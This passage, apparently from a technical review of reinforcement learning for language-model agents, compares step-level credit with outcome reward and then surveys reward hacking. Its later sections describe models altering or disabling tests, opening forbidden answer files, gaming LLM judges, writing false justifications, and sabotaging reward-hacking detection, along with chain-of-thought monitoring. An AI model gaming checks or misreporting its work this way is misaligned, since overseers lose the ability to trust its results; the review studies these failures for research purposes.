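A more decisive experiment would change the pretraining data. A developer could train two models of the same size from scratch, one on an ordinary corpus and the other on a corpus with terminal logs, pull requests, tutorials and agent transcripts replaced by the same number of tokens of other text. She would then give both models the same reinforcement learning and, in a separate comparison, train both on the same demonstrations. The tasks should be newer than either corpus. Before and after each kind of training, she would measure Pass@(k,T) and the quality of single actions, including actions after errors.

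If the records matter little, the two models should have similar success rates over many attempts, and training with reward should bring them to about the same level. If models learn to act from the records, the filtered model should start near zero and stay there when trained with reward alone, but demonstrations should help it catch up.

No filter would remove every description of a procedure, since recipes and novels contain them too. Removing different amounts from several corpora would be more informative than a single comparison. The experiment would be expensive because the models would have to be large enough to solve some tasks when trained on the full corpus. A useful additional test would be to remove only the records that contain failed attempts and repairs, because Zhu and colleagues found the clearest gains from reinforcement learning in recovery from errors.

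## Does credit for single steps beat outcome reward at equal cost?

If reward mostly teaches a model to combine familiar actions more reliably, a developer will want the credit rule that does this at the lowest cost. Most step-credit methods beat GRPO in tests run by the methods' own developers, often by more than 10 percentage points on ALFWorld. But those tests usually compare methods after the same number of updates, not after equal spending on tokens and machine time. Any extra money spent on a step-credit method could instead pay for more attempts with plain outcome reward.

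Zhang lists as an open question whether, with a fixed budget, it is better to make many attempts with crude credit or fewer attempts with precise credit. Zhang conjectures that precise credit becomes more worthwhile as attempts get longer.

### The price of a continuation

Averaging fresh continuations, as VinePPO does, is the most direct way to estimate a step's effect, and an expensive one. Suppose the program samples $K$ continuations from each of $B$ points spread evenly along an attempt. Each continuation covers half an attempt on average, so an attempt with step credit costs

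$$1 + \frac{KB}{2}$$

times as many tokens as a plain one.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods with GRPO in 1,668 training runs on small models solving maths problems. The comparisons matched the number of updates, generated tokens or hours of training. The main step-reward method sampled four continuations from each of five points in a solution to estimate value, then added the changes in value to GRPO's advantage. By the formula, each attempt uses 11 times as many tokens, and continuations account for 91 per cent of them, which matches the measured share. With 12.25 million tokens, GRPO completed 584 updates and the step-reward method completed only 50.

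After equal numbers of updates, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 1.5 points higher with the step reward than with GRPO. The step reward fell behind when the comparison included its cost. The table shows the gap in percentage points of accuracy over twelve training seeds.

| Continuations per point | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
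| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

(An earlier set of five seeds with four continuations showed a loss of 14.3 points at equal tokens.) The losses are smaller at equal training time than at equal tokens because a token in a continuation takes less time than a token in an ordinary attempt. The program generates continuations in large batches and never trains on them.

The comparisons at equal time stop early, when the step reward has used up its tokens. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another study with longer solutions and trained each method for at least as long as GRPO needed to use its whole budget. With four continuations at each point in a solution, the step reward still finished 3.3 points behind GRPO. With one continuation, it finished 1.1 points behind, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. A method modelled on VinePPO also finished 1.1 points behind, though that gap was statistically clearer.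 Learned critics generate no extra text, and one version finished 0.7 points ahead of GRPO at equal tokens. But fitting that critic added almost a quarter to the training time, and at equal time it finished 0.7 points behind.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kazemnejad and colleagues, whose VinePPO beat GRPO. However, Singh and colleagues tested an adaptation of VinePPO, while the original used nine continuations at every reasoning step and started from models already fine-tuned for the task. Their main runs also cut solutions off at 380 tokens, a limit that 73 per cent of the untrained model's solutions reached, so every model partly learned to finish within the limit. With a limit of 768 tokens, the shortfall at equal tokens was 6.6 points. The size of the shortfall therefore depends on the set-up, but no continuation method in these tests improved results enough to justify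 its extra computation.

The same arithmetic is discouraging for agents. If only one of a task's $T$ steps affects the result, perfect step credit would cut the number of attempts needed by a factor of about $T$. But sampling $K$ continuations from every step multiplies the compute per attempt by $1 + KT/2$, which is more than $T$ when $K$ is 2 or more. A single continuation per step could at best halve the total compute, and it gives a very poor estimate. So if Zhang's conjecture is right, credit for long tasks will have to come from a few well-chosen branch points or from a source that takes less compute.

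### Step credit at almost no extra cost

GiGPO's same-state comparisons add only about half a second to a six-minute update. For methods like this, comparing results after the same number of updates is close to comparing them after the same training time.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on GiGPO with a method called GACA. It mixes GiGPO's whole-attempt score, $A^E$, and same-state score, $A^S$, in proportions that vary from step to step:

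$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A^E_t + \lambda_t\,A^S_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}u_t,\ 1\right)$$

Here $u_t$ measures how surprising the model's output at step $t$ was. It is the output's average negative log-probability per token, divided by the average for the attempt. A typical step has $u_t = 1$ and gets three-quarters of its credit from the same-state score, while a step twice as surprising gets all of its credit from that score. The reasoning is that a surprising output probably marks a point where the model could easily have done something else, so a comparison within the same state is more informative.

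The developers compared this rule with fixed proportions on ALFWorld, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also shuffled the values of $u_t$ among the steps of each attempt.

| Weight on the same-state score | Success rate, per cent |
|---|---|
| 0 (whole-attempt score only) | 85.94 |
| 0.25 | 91.20 |
| 0.5 | 93.05 |
| 0.75 | 92.41 |
| 1 (same-state score only) | 84.60 |
| Varies with surprise (GACA) | 96.88 |
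| Varies, but shuffled among steps | 88.54 |

An equal mixture of step credit and the whole-attempt score beat the whole-attempt score alone by about 7 points at practically the same cost. This is the most favourable evidence for step credit among the controlled tests. Shuffling the weights lowered performance by 8.3 points, to below all three fixed mixtures, so it seems to matter which steps get which weight.

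These figures carry some uncertainty. The 96.88 comes from one training run, in which the developers tested the model every five updates and reported the best result, from update 275. They used the same tests to choose that update and to score it. At update 150, three tests of one trained model gave 89.1, 89.8 and 97.7 per cent, a spread slightly wider than the effect of shuffling. Averaging three tests reduces this noise but doesn't remove differences between training runs.

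The developers also checked the reasoning behind $u_t$ by restoring 64 states and sampling new actions from them. Two fresh outputs led to different actions 17.9 per cent of the time at the more surprising steps, compared with 10.4 per cent at the less surprising ones. The estimated effect of the choice of action was smaller at the more surprising steps, but the margin of error included a difference in either direction. The score therefore identifies steps where the agent is undecided, but these may not be the steps that determine whether it completes the task.

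### Concentrated credit in an online shop

In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got a result that favours spreading credit evenly. They used the retail tasks in τ²-Bench, where a program compares the shop's final database with the correct one. A successful attempt usually takes five to eight tool calls. To exchange an item, for example, the agent has to look up the customer, retrieve the order, find the replacement and record the exchange.

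For each of five seeds, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made one batch of 48 attempts. The researchers trained several copies of the model on that batch, each with a different credit rule, so no rule could benefit from a luckier set of attempts. They tested each copy on 19 new tasks and measured the share of necessary database changes it made correctly.

| Credit rule | Average score | Change from the untrained model |
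|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 | |
| Pass or fail, same credit for every turn | 0.484 | −0.038 |
| Partial score, same credit for every turn | 0.563 | +0.041 |
| Partial score, credit only for turns that changed the database correctly | 0.510 | −0.012 |
| Partial score, credit moved to random turns (four seeds) | 0.513 | −0.016 |

Training on pass or fail lowered the score in four of the five seeds. Giving partial credit for the final database, spread evenly over the turns, raised the score by 0.041 on average. Concentrating that credit on the turns that made visible progress scored 0.053 lower than spreading it evenly, and was worse in every seed. Moving the concentrated credit to random turns did not lower the score further.

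Zhou and colleagues explain this by how little of the work the verifier can detect. In 98 per cent of attempts, all the visible progress came from a single turn, the one that wrote to the database. The lookups changed nothing in the database, so they got no credit, although the exchange was impossible without them. If $k$ turns receive credit and success requires a chain of $C$ calls, the covered share is

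$$V_d = \frac{k}{C}$$

which is about 0.15 here. In a small simulation, concentrated credit overtook an even spread only when this share exceeded about 0.8. A program that only checks for changes can't reach that level on tasks that consist mostly of reading and searching.

The pattern also appeared on BFCL, where a program checks the state after every turn but detects only about two of the five or six necessary steps. Over eight seeds, concentrating credit on the detected steps lowered the success rate by 3.6 percentage points compared with spreading it evenly, and moving it to random turns lowered the rate by 3.4 points. With ToolACE-2-8B, a Llama-based model specialised for tool use, concentrating credit lowered the rate by 4.8 points over 32 seeds.

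The even spread in the main comparison gives every turn the full advantage, so its total credit is several times larger. This is a weakness, although a cap on the gradient kept the updates about the same size. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the ToolACE test with equal total credit. Putting all the credit on one turn scored 4.8 points lower than spreading it over all turns, and putting it on the steps visible to the checker scored 1.7 points lower. Dividing it among all the tool calls made no clear difference. The gap shrank as the credit covered more of the chain, which is consistent with their explanation.

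The experiment covers only the first update, so it doesn't show what any of these rules would do over a whole training run. The harm from pass-or-fail reward is especially weak evidence against outcome reward in general, since Meituan's much longer training, mainly on outcomes, raised its model's score on τ²-Bench by more than 8 points. The measurements are also noisy. When the researchers retested four of their trained models, the scores changed by between −0.042 and +0.159. Testing all the rules together removes only the noise they share. The credit rules made no detectable difference with a 4-billion-parameter model, which completed the necessary chain of calls in only 24 per cent of attempts.

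### Two different shuffles

Shuffling made almost no difference in Zhou and colleagues' online shop test but lowered performance by 8 points in GACA's ALFWorld test. The two tests shuffled different things, however. Zhou and colleagues moved the credit itself to other turns. Nearly all of it had been on the final write and none on the lookups, so there was little useful information to lose. GACA's test kept each step's whole-attempt score and same-state score, and shuffled only the proportions in which they were mixed. The comparison is therefore between ways of mixing two kinds of credit, and it never leaves most of the chain without any.

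The step scores also measure different things. Progress in the database shows when a result appears, but not which action made it more likely. Suppose half of an agent's attempts skip looking up the order and then fail. The lookup raises the chance of success, so an accurate value difference would give it positive credit even though the database didn't change. GiGPO also credits early steps, because it compares everything that follows from them. In a smaller test on BFCL, Zhou and colleagues gave each turn credit for all the progress that came after it, which worked about as well as spreading credit evenly. Their results are strong evidence against rewarding only visible progress, but they don't rule out that better estimates of a step's effect could help.

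ALFWorld is also a favourable setting for GACA. In a sample of the trained agent's attempts, 96 per cent of steps began with an observation that also occurred elsewhere in the group. Coding tasks would probably have far fewer such matches.

A more direct control would keep the whole-attempt score and shuffle only the same-state scores among the steps. If the agent still did just as well, the gain couldn't come from crediting the right steps. That result is plausible because Wang's placebo predictions worked as well as correct ones.

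Zhou and colleagues expect their result to extend to SWE-bench, WebArena (a set of web tasks) and OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer), because the benchmarks' scoring programs check only the final state. They inferred this from the programs' code and didn't train agents on any of the three. So the comparisons here don't show how the credit rules would rank on long software or web tasks.

### Why the published scores don't settle it

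Zhang read 42 papers on credit assignment in full and recorded whether each compared methods at equal budgets, tested the credit rule separately from other changes, reported its extra cost, and repeated its training runs. Only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of the 27 on agents reported repeated training. The sample wasn't random, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. They also cover only what the papers reported and don't measure whether the methods work.

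Small differences in set-up can also matter as much as the credit rule. In the HGPO paper, GiGPO scored 90.2 per cent on ALFWorld when the agent could see its last two steps and 93.3 per cent when it could see four.

Unequal training time can produce a similar gap. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares GACA's score of 96.88 per cent after 275 updates with scores for GiGPO and HGPO after 150 or 160. After 150 updates, GACA had reached 92.2 per cent, slightly below the 92.8 per cent that HGPO scored with the same length of history. GACA's lead over HGPO may therefore come from longer training.

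Some reported savings also apply to only part of training. CARL, which trains only on the actions where the agent was most uncertain, matched its full version with 72 per cent fewer gradient updates. But in GACA's timings on ALFWorld, generating attempts took 319 of the 372 seconds in each round of training, and updating the model took about 30. If CARL cut that updating time by 72 per cent, the total would fall by only about 6 per cent.

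A poorly tuned baseline can also make a new method look better. When Singh and colleagues doubled GRPO's learning rate on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 1.9 points. This matched the gain from choosing problems the model was predicted to solve about half the time, which had looked like an improvement over GRPO. A step-credit method that beats an untuned GRPO by a point or two may have no advantage over a tuned one.

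### What restored states and logs can show

Zhang also asks what evidence would show that the credit for a single step is right, and proves two results.

The first is the basis for comparing actions from a restored state. If $\rho$ stands for the rules that both branches follow afterwards, the average difference in reward between the original action $a$ and an alternative $a'$ is an unbiased estimate of

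$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a, \rho] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a', \rho]$$

The effect of opening the error trace depends on what it is compared with. In the four attempts at the failing test, opening the trace led to success two-thirds of the time and guessing never did, so the effect of opening the trace instead of guessing is 2/3. The agent's usual behavior from S1 succeeds half the time, so the effect compared with that is 1/6. The policy gradient uses this second difference, which is called the advantage.

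The other result applies to the technicians' log that omits the warning light. It may be impossible to tell from that log whether restarting the server helps or harms, however many entries it has. Suppose the light is on half the time. The table gives two ways the server might respond to the action the technicians didn't take.

| Warning light | Action taken | Result | Other action, server X | Other action, server Y |
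|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | restart | works | waiting fails | waiting works |
| Off | wait | works | restarting works | restarting breaks it |

With server X, restarting is 1 better than waiting when the light is on and makes no difference when it is off, so its average effect is +1/2. With server Y, restarting makes no difference when the light is on and is 1 worse than waiting when it is off, so its average effect is −1/2. Both servers produce the same log, in which half the actions are restarts, half are waits, and all succeed.

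A log can show an action's effect only if it records everything that influenced both the choice and the result, and if people sometimes took each action in each situation. Adding the light to the log wouldn't be enough, because the technicians never wait when it is on and never restart when it is off.

An agent's own attempts are better evidence than such a log. The agent picks its action at random given its context, so if two attempts have exactly the same context, any difference in their actions is due to chance. That is why outcome reward is right on average. The problem returns when a method merges attempts with different histories, or when a model judges steps in records of people whose reasons it can't see.

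### A test at equal cost

A decisive test would use long tasks in environments that can be copied, such as software repairs that take 20, 50 or 100 steps. Every method would start from the same model, have its learning rate tuned separately, and get the same budget. The budget would cover every generated token and all machine time, including the time to restore environments, which can take minutes for a large codebase.

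She would compare at least four credit rules:

- GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward
- GRPO with a partial score for the final result
- a step-credit method added to the better of those two
- the same method with its step scores shuffled within each attempt, which keeps the amount of credit and the number of credited steps the same

One run of each rule wouldn't be enough. GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld has a standard deviation of roughly 4 points between training runs. If that also held here, she would need about ten runs of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference.

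For a sample of steps, she would also restore the state, try other actions, repeat some branches unchanged to measure chance variation, and check whether the assigned credits match the measured effects.

If Zhang's conjecture is right, the step-credit method should beat both versions of GRPO by a margin that grows with the length of the task, and shuffling should remove most of that margin. If the shuffled version does just as well, any gain must come from something other than crediting the right steps. If GRPO with a partial score does as well even on 100-step tasks, developers would do better to spend their money on verifiers that can grade a failed attempt.

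## What the training signal rewards besides the task

A credit rule can only divide up the score that the verifier returns. Training then reinforces whatever came before a high score, including habits that have little to do with the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example from a video game. Developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin, which earned the same reward as long as the coin stayed there.

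Other shortcuts exploit a weakness in the evaluation itself, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reserves the term reward hacking for these.

### A fifth attempt at the failing test

Suppose we add a fifth attempt, E, at the same failing test. E opens the error trace and reaches S2, but then changes the test to accept the wrong answer the program already gives. The test passes and E scores 1. Three of the five attempts now score 1, so the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49.

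| Action | GRPO | Value difference |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and E open the error trace | +0.82 | +0.15 |
| A and B edit the right function | +0.82 | +0.25 |
| E changes the test | +0.82 | +0.25 |
| C opens the error trace | −1.22 | +0.15 |
| C edits the wrong file | −1.22 | −0.75 |
| D edits by guesswork | −1.22 | −0.60 |

E's change to the test gets the same credit as a real repair. More precise credit doesn't help, because changing the test does raise the chance of a pass, from 3/4 to 1. Fresh continuations and hindsight ratios would also credit the change, since they too are based on the score. Adding E lowers the credit for the real repair, which was +1/3 with four attempts, because a pass from S2 is now more common.

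An overseer who judged each action without using the result could tell the two apart. She would approve of opening the trace and repairing the function, and she would reject the change to the test if she recognised what it did. Programmers sometimes correct a test that is wrong, so E's edit would look reasonable if the model had written in the preceding thought that the expected answer was out of date.

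Training reinforces shortcuts most when the task is hard. Suppose an agent at S2 attempts an honest repair 99 per cent of the time and changes the test 1 per cent of the time. If honest repairs work 5 per cent of the time and changing the test always works, the overall success rate is about 6 per cent. Changing the test then has an advantage of +0.94, while an honest repair has an advantage of about −0.01, so training makes honest attempts slightly less likely on average. If honest repairs worked 95 per cent of the time, changing the test would have an advantage of only about 0.05. In the extreme case, the task's test is wrong and only cheating earns a reward.

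Models do learn this sort of trick. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers deliberately gave a model write access to its tests during reinforcement learning on coding problems, and it replaced the checks with print statements that always passed. They note that restricting access is generally simpler than changing the model. An agent may not need write access, though. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open. Ordinary outcome training taught them to open it almost every time.

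Models can also learn to cheat by imitation. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) built a small environment in which a model can either solve a maths puzzle or tamper with the program that tests its answer. They checked the mathematics separately, so they could count the cheating accurately. When they fine-tuned models on another model's attempts, the models learned to cheat even when only 1 per cent of those attempts contained cheating. The cheating came back in later reinforcement learning, which strengthened it and spread it to other kinds of task. Filtering the attempts by outcome wouldn't have removed the bad examples, because they pass the test.

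### How far the cheating spreads

Learning to cheat on tests may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic examined this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, through hints in its prompt or synthetic documents. They then trained it on real coding environments that Anthropic had used for reinforcement learning and knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to end the program before any test could run, which counted as a pass.

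The model learned to cheat. It also became more willing to help malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims, none of which the training had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but not in agent tasks.

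Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which is called inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting didn't stop the cheating, but it largely kept it from leading to other harmful behaviour, perhaps because a model that has permission to cheat isn't learning to disobey. Since the researchers supplied the tricks and chose environments vulnerable to them, the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in normal training.

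Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with an open 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used GRPO on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution couldn't pass. As cheating approached 100 per cent of attempts, the model also scored higher on tests of misaligned behaviour, such as whether it would frame a colleague for a financial offence. Adding "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the training prompt kept those scores close to those of models that never cheated. However, Jose and Stastny cite another 2026 replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

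They also tried to change the model's view of cheating in advance, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, even under challenge. But after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. What a model says about a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for it. (Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the scoring.)

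A later Anthropic experiment suggests that the damage can be narrower. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model on tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and showing it an obvious grader. This would fit a model that has learned to look for whatever determines its score. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

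Højmark and colleagues test for reward-seeking more directly. They train a model on documents about what its grader favors and what another authority favors, such as users or the law, then measure which one the model follows. They repeat this with versions of the model from different points in reinforcement learning. Their result may not hold for every model, since vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce it with the open model Olmo 3.

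### Is it safer to judge the steps?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a pass-or-fail result compresses everything the developer cares about into one number. Such a result also puts no limits on how the agent passes. Scoring the agent's steps could add those limits.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on each reasoning step with feedback on the final answer alone, using school maths problems and a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model generated many solutions or steps, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the ones they selected. People then read solutions with correct final answers from each trained model and marked the wrong steps. In the table, every model used a reward model to help choose its final answer from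 96 samples.

| Starting point | What reinforcement learning selected | Wrong answers, per cent | Correct answers with a wrong step, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | correct final answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Examples in the prompt | solutions favoured by a reward model trained on outcomes | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Imitation of people's solutions | correct final answers | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| Imitation of people's solutions | steps favoured by a reward model trained on people's judgements | 12.9 | 3.8 |

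When training selected solutions on final answers alone, about one in eight of the solutions that reached the right answer still contained a wrong step. Judging individual steps reduced that share to 3.8 per cent, but so did starting from imitation, which is a kind of feedback on steps. Even a reward model trained only on outcomes helped, and its predictions matched people's labels for the steps better than they matched the outcomes.

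The differences are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4 falls to 2.1 if a wrong step counts only when both raters marked it, and rises to 22.8 if one rater is enough. The model was also solving maths problems, where it had no tests to alter. So the experiment supports step feedback as a way to get sound reasoning, but gives little evidence about whether it prevents agents from cheating.

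### Padding, and the worst step

A step judge gives the agent more scores to exploit. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen models on maths with a process reward model and traced much of this exploitation to adding up the scores. In the usual formula, the value of a step is the expected sum of the discounted scores from that step onward, which can grow with the number of steps. Suppose a judge scores four steps 0.8, 0.7, −0.5 and 0.6, where the third contains the mistake. Without discounting, their returns are 1.6, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6, so even the mistake has a positive return before any baseline is subtracted. Five more steps at the end, scored 0.6 each, would add 3 to every one of these returns. In one training example, the solution began with three steps of general thinking, which the judge scored highly, followed by calculations that went wrong. Training made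 the thinking more likely and the calculations less likely, and the model learned to think without solving the problem.

Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead. If step $w$ has the lowest score in the solution, the return is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The four returns become −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0, and extra agreeable steps change nothing. (Value differences avoid padding for another reason, since they add up to the same total however many steps there are.)

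Summing the judge's scores made training collapse almost immediately. When it used the minimum score instead, PURE took 30 per cent as many updates to match training that rewarded correct answers. The best model, which averaged 53.3 per cent on five maths benchmarks, supplemented the judge's scores with checked answers for a tenth of the training problems.

Using the minimum didn't end the gaming either. Cheng and colleagues also saw answers shrink to a single step or none, and they changed the baseline calculation to prevent the one-step answers. In other cases, the answer checker itself accepted long, repetitive solutions, and training collapsed within five updates.

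Using the minimum also seems badly suited to agents, because they can repair their mistakes. If an agent opens the wrong file, closes it and finishes the job, its return for the steps up to the mistake would be the same as if it had given up. That would discourage recovery from errors, which Zhu and colleagues found to be the clearest benefit of reinforcement learning. PURE was tested only on maths, so its results don't show whether this happens with agents.

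### Gaming the judge

Agents can also satisfy a judge without making progress. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) rewards coding agents partly for good working habits, such as repeatedly fixing and retesting a program. A language model judges some of these habits, and an agent can mislead the model by running the same test command several times. The developers therefore added programs that check for repeated or empty commands and score each step −1 or 0, so an agent can't earn points by passing the checks. This should prevent padding, but an agent that does nothing also avoids every penalty, so some other reward has to get the agent to act.

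*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports similar problems in software that lets agents improve themselves. One change with no real content raised the score because its phrasing suited the judge. The developers had tuned the judge on 15 code directories until it agreed with people's labels 80 per cent of the time, but on the full set of 54 repositories it agreed only 51.9 per cent of the time. Some agents also cheated on outcomes in early runs by finding saved results from previous tests and copying the expected answers.

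*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, says that every component added to a reward gives the model something else to exploit. Developers can make a judge harder to fool by keeping it up to date or letting it investigate. According to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), WebRL trains its reward model on the agent's own recent attempts, and ProRe sends an agent into the live environment to check whether the work was done. The survey still considers it an open problem to keep a judge reliable while an agent trains against it for a long time.

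Penalties for detected cheating have a related weakness. If a monitor catches every blatant change to a test but misses subtle ones, the subtle ones become the only kind of cheating that is still rewarded. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the model learn from flagged attempts, but storing what it learns from them in separate parameters and deleting those afterwards. In the paper's tests, this could also remove cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, though the tests used only small models and simple monitors.

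On this evidence, judging individual steps is safer only when the judge can recognise a bad step and can still do so as the agent changes. MONA removes the agent's incentive to set up a trick several steps ahead, but it relies on the same kind of judgement of each action.

### Credit for thoughts

Suppose E wrote, before changing the test, that the expected answer was out of date. GRPO gives this false claim an advantage of +0.82, the same as the edit. If the claim had no influence on what the agent did afterwards, the updates that raise and lower its probability would cancel out over many attempts. A single batch could still reinforce it, which may be how the echo trap arises. But if the claim makes the model more likely to change the test, it contributes to the reward, and training will reinforce it even though it is false.

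Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes experiments in which Anthropic's researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The researchers then rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints, and the models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

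Zaman and Srivastava argued in July 2026, however, that a hint can shape the written reasoning without being named there, so leaving it out doesn't necessarily make an explanation unfaithful. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

The case for scoring thoughts is that they contain information the actions lack. An overseer who reads "I'll make the test expect what the program returns" doesn't have to infer why the agent edited the test. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that a GPT-4o model detected reward hacking in coding agents much better when it could read their thoughts than when it could see only their actions and outputs. Scoring thoughts could also distinguish a sound plan from a lucky guess, which an outcome reward can't do from a single attempt.

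The argument against letting a grader read thoughts is that they are easy to change. A grader that reads E's excuse may find it convincing and reward the agent, when the altered test on its own would have looked suspicious. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) observes that thoughts may reveal things that training penalises in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. Rewarding or penalising the thoughts themselves can make them less informative.

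OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under its guidelines, automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should also avoid reinforcing reward hacks and adjust graders to penalise them. OpenAI describes the guidelines as early and expects to change them.

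A policy of this kind is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's report that a technical error had exposed about 8 per cent of thoughts to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had affected far fewer Opus 4.6 episodes.

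Training still affects thoughts that are hidden from the grader. E's excuse can't influence a grader that never reads it, but if the altered test passes, the excuse still gets a share of the credit. This indirect effect seems to be small so far. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at current frontier scale doesn't appear to make thoughts meaningfully less useful to a monitor. Goodfire instead penalised signals inside the model that are associated with cheating. Booth reports that this sharply reduced cheating, but in models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

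### What evidence would decide

The usual ways of checking step credit can't show whether an action is safe. Zhang recommends comparing a judge's scores with what happens when the agent takes different actions from the same restored state. In the failing-test example, altering the test leads to a pass, so a judge that had rejected the alteration would score worse on this comparison. The comparison needs a second measure of success that the agent can't influence and that isn't used in training, like the separate check in *Countdown-Code*.

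With such a measure, developers could train copies of one model on long software tasks that contain known loopholes. Some loopholes should be obvious from a single action, some should take several innocent-looking steps, and some should be new to the judge's designers. One copy would train on outcomes alone, a second on outcomes and a step judge, and a third on step approval given without the outcome. A fourth would train on outcomes, with the judge's budget spent on protecting the tests instead. Developers would run each version that has a judge twice, once with the judge reading the model's thoughts and once without.

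The training would have to continue long after the scores stop improving, because a judge that works at first may fail once the agent has adapted to it. The developers would track honest successes and hidden cheating throughout, then test each model on ungraded tasks for the wider misbehaviour that Anthropic found. They could also study why a habit spread, using the framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This could help separate the judge's effect from that of the outcome reward.

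Process feedback would seem safer if models still rarely cheated when given unfamiliar loopholes, without solving far fewer tasks honestly. Developers would have little reason to prefer it if the judge's scores kept rising while the hidden measure stalled, or if protecting the tests worked just as well.
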